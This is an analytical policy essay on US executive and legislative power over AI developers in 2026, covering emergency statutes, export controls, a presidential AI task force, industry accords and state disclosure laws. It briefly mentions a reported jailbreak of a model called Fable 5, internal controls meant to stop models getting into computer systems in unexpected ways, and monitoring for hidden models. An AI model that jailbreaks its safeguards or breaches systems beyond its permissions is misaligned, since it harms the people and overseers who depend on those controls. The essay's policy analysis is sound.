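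The November 2026 elections will not give opponents a veto-proof majority. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, put the Democrats at no fewer than 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats just after the vote, with two Senate races and 25 House races still uncalled. Even if they won all of these, reaching 56 and 277 seats, they would need 11 Republican senators and 13 Republican representatives to override a veto.

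From January, a simple majority can also hold hearings, subpoena the officials who sign private letters, refuse funding, and let the DPA expire. Because the DPA ends unless Congress renews it, a president who wants to keep Title I has to bargain for it. He does not have to bargain for IEEPA or export controls, which have no end date.

Congress hasn't made much use of this advantage. It last renewed the DPA as part of a stopgap spending bill, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A member who objected to Title I would have had to vote against funding the government.

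### The administration's position in late 2026

The administration has no plans for a new AI law, but it has given officials more ways to use existing laws. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). The force reports to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and his vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum against the company.

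The group adopted its charter on October 15, which set a deadline 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At that first meeting, officials agreed to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and jailbreaks and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. These plans could still change. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a Cabinet fiercely divided over AI that the group has to reconcile.

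*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael is in charge of building the warning system. The day after the group's first meeting, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) adds that he mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. He gave Fable 5 as his example, saying that Anthropic would not withdraw the model after officials learned of the jailbreak and that the government imposed the controls less than two hours later. He said the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

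This is a fair warning if "cooperate" means fixing a dangerous flaw. But Congress wrote the export rules to control what leaves the country, and a company that is merely unhelpful is not exporting anything. A developer could quote Michael's interview in a retaliation suit. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents, because the official who receives their incident reports has threatened them with penalties.

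The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, federal prosecutors must notify the task force, when it asks, before opening an AI investigation or seeking charges. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same company under different theories. It would also make it easier for political appointees to learn early of a case against a friendly chief executive and slow it down. No evidence has emerged that they have done so.

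The White House accord of September 29 is softer, a one-page promise of internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews signed by executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Trump called it "morally binding". Nothing released by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

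After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced dates for the accord. It said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They are not designed to detect a hidden model that works as its owner intends, which only the auditor or the board committee has much chance of noticing.

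### The case for acting fast

Supporters of strong executive power have a serious argument. A thief can copy a model in under half an hour, which is less time than Congress needs to schedule a hearing. The intelligence agencies work for the president, and they may be the only ones who know that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights. Rules written in advance also tend to miss new dangers. For example, Biden's computing thresholds would have missed a small general-purpose model with one dangerous capability.

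Wrongly suspending a model may do less harm than wrongly leaving it available. After a mistaken suspension, the company loses sales and its customers lose a tool for a few weeks, but if officials fail to act and the weights spread, nobody can get them back. Whatever the legal defects of the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had a new safeguard against the reported jailbreak within weeks.

Another argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reported that Michael warned in September against leaving too much power with a small group of AI executives, though he also opposed nationalizing their companies. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said officials won't "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch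 for their own safety work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the group is considering how the government could check safety claims itself.

I think the argument from speed is convincing for the first few days, when it justifies letting officials act before a judge has ruled. It does little to justify keeping an order unpublished in its third week, or never letting a court review the evidence. The argument from irreversible harm also applies to presidents, since a country might not recover from one who used a seized model to stay in office.

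Libertarians such as Grabow object that the powers have become too broad. They argue that if a statute lets a president direct private companies whenever he says defense requires it, better procedures will not narrow his power. The April energy determinations support this argument. But if Congress let the DPA lapse, section 705 would expire along with Title I, and officials would lose one of the mildest ways of finding out what a company has.

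Democrats have mostly objected to how the administration chooses its targets and to the lack of law behind its choices. When Trump banned Anthropic's products in February, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, questioned whether the decision was based on careful analysis or politics. Addressing this objection would require more rules for AI companies, but most libertarians want fewer, so the two groups agree on little besides limiting the president. Such rules could restrain a president only if they limited his discretion, since a Democratic president could use a vague AI law just as selectively.

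After the Fable outage, Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for a step between those two extremes. A power to restrict one dangerous function, or to require a fix by a set date, would give officials less reason to take a whole model offline.

### Would the DPA Modernization Act help?

The bill closest to passing is H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also extend the DPA to September 30, 2031.

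If this had been law in February, Hegseth would have needed a declared national emergency to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Trump could have declared one the same day, because the National Emergencies Act doesn't define the term, but he would have had to publish the declaration and explain it to Congress. That requirement would be some check on an official who prefers to make threats in private, but it wouldn't stop a determined president.

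Other parts of the bill would strengthen congressional oversight in some ways and weaken it in others. The bill would end the president's power to waive notice to Congress for large loans and loan guarantees. But it would also drop the rule that the largest purchases and subsidies under Title III need an act of Congress, and by extending the DPA for five years, it would remove the regular deadlines that give Congress leverage.

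The bill had no Senate companion in mid-August. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, someone will have to introduce it again. It also doesn't change export controls, so it would not have affected the Fable 5 order.

### Emergencies that expire

Another proposal, Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019, would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless majorities in both houses voted to continue it. Under current law, an emergency continues unless Congress votes to end it, and a president who vetoes that decision needs the support of only one third of one house to block an override.

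Requiring Congress to approve an emergency within 30 days would be a large improvement for emergencies in general but a small one for AI. Lee's bill exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, apparently to protect ordinary sanctions, and IEEPA is the main emergency statute a president would use on an AI developer. Even without the exemption, 30 days is a long time in this industry. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, so a president could have imposed them under an emergency and lifted them without facing a vote.

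### A judge within a week

Prompt court review would be a stronger limit. Anthropic got a preliminary injunction against the February ban 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a federal court. At that speed, a suit filed the day the Fable 5 letter arrived would have produced a ruling one day before the controls ended. Anthropic was negotiating instead of suing, and the customer that did sue waited 11 days to file.

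Judicial review shouldn't depend on someone being brave enough to sue the government. Congress already has a precedent in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the attorney general start emergency wiretapping at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately but require the department to present its evidence to a judge within a week, in a closed hearing if necessary. The order would lapse if the government missed the deadline.

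The surveillance court also shows the risk of hearing only from the government, as it normally does. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Unlike a wiretap target, a developer would know about the order and could argue against it, though its lawyers would need security clearances. Congress would also have to tell the judge to examine the evidence properly, because the usual deference might otherwise make the hearing a formality.

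None of this would touch the private bargain between a president and an insider, which involves no order at all.

### Disclosure laws in place of emergency orders

A standing disclosure law applies to every company above a certain size, which makes it harder for officials to single one out. It also gives officials information before a crisis, while they still have time to think about it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing hidden models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish safety plans. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously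 injured. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

To hide a dangerous model from California, the chief executive of a large company would have to avoid assessing it, leave the assessment out of the company's disclosures, or lie. The last two are violations, and each gives colleagues something specific to report. Most of these duties don't apply to a small company with little revenue, however capable its model, or to a researcher working without her employer's knowledge. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a leading developer with a major secret to keep.

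New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's 29-day delay after finding the Australian Medicare breach would have exceeded that deadline by 26 days, had the law applied.

The European Union's AI Act grants stronger powers. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for information, and can test the model itself if the answers are inadequate. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, and a deadline. A private letter from Commerce to an American company may not include these details. But the act mainly covers models that a company puts on the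 European market, so a model used only within the company probably falls outside it.

An insider can evade any of these laws by lying, as he could evade a section 705 demand. But they improve on section 705 by requiring a company to answer on a fixed date, whether or not the president is angry with it, and by giving a state or foreign regulator a copy of the answer. A president who wanted exclusive use of a hidden model would then have to worry about California and the European Union as well as Congress.

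The administration may try to overturn the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department's new task force has taken over that group's work. If the task force succeeded against California and New York before Congress passed a federal disclosure law, officials would know less about unreleased models and would have more reason to use an emergency order.
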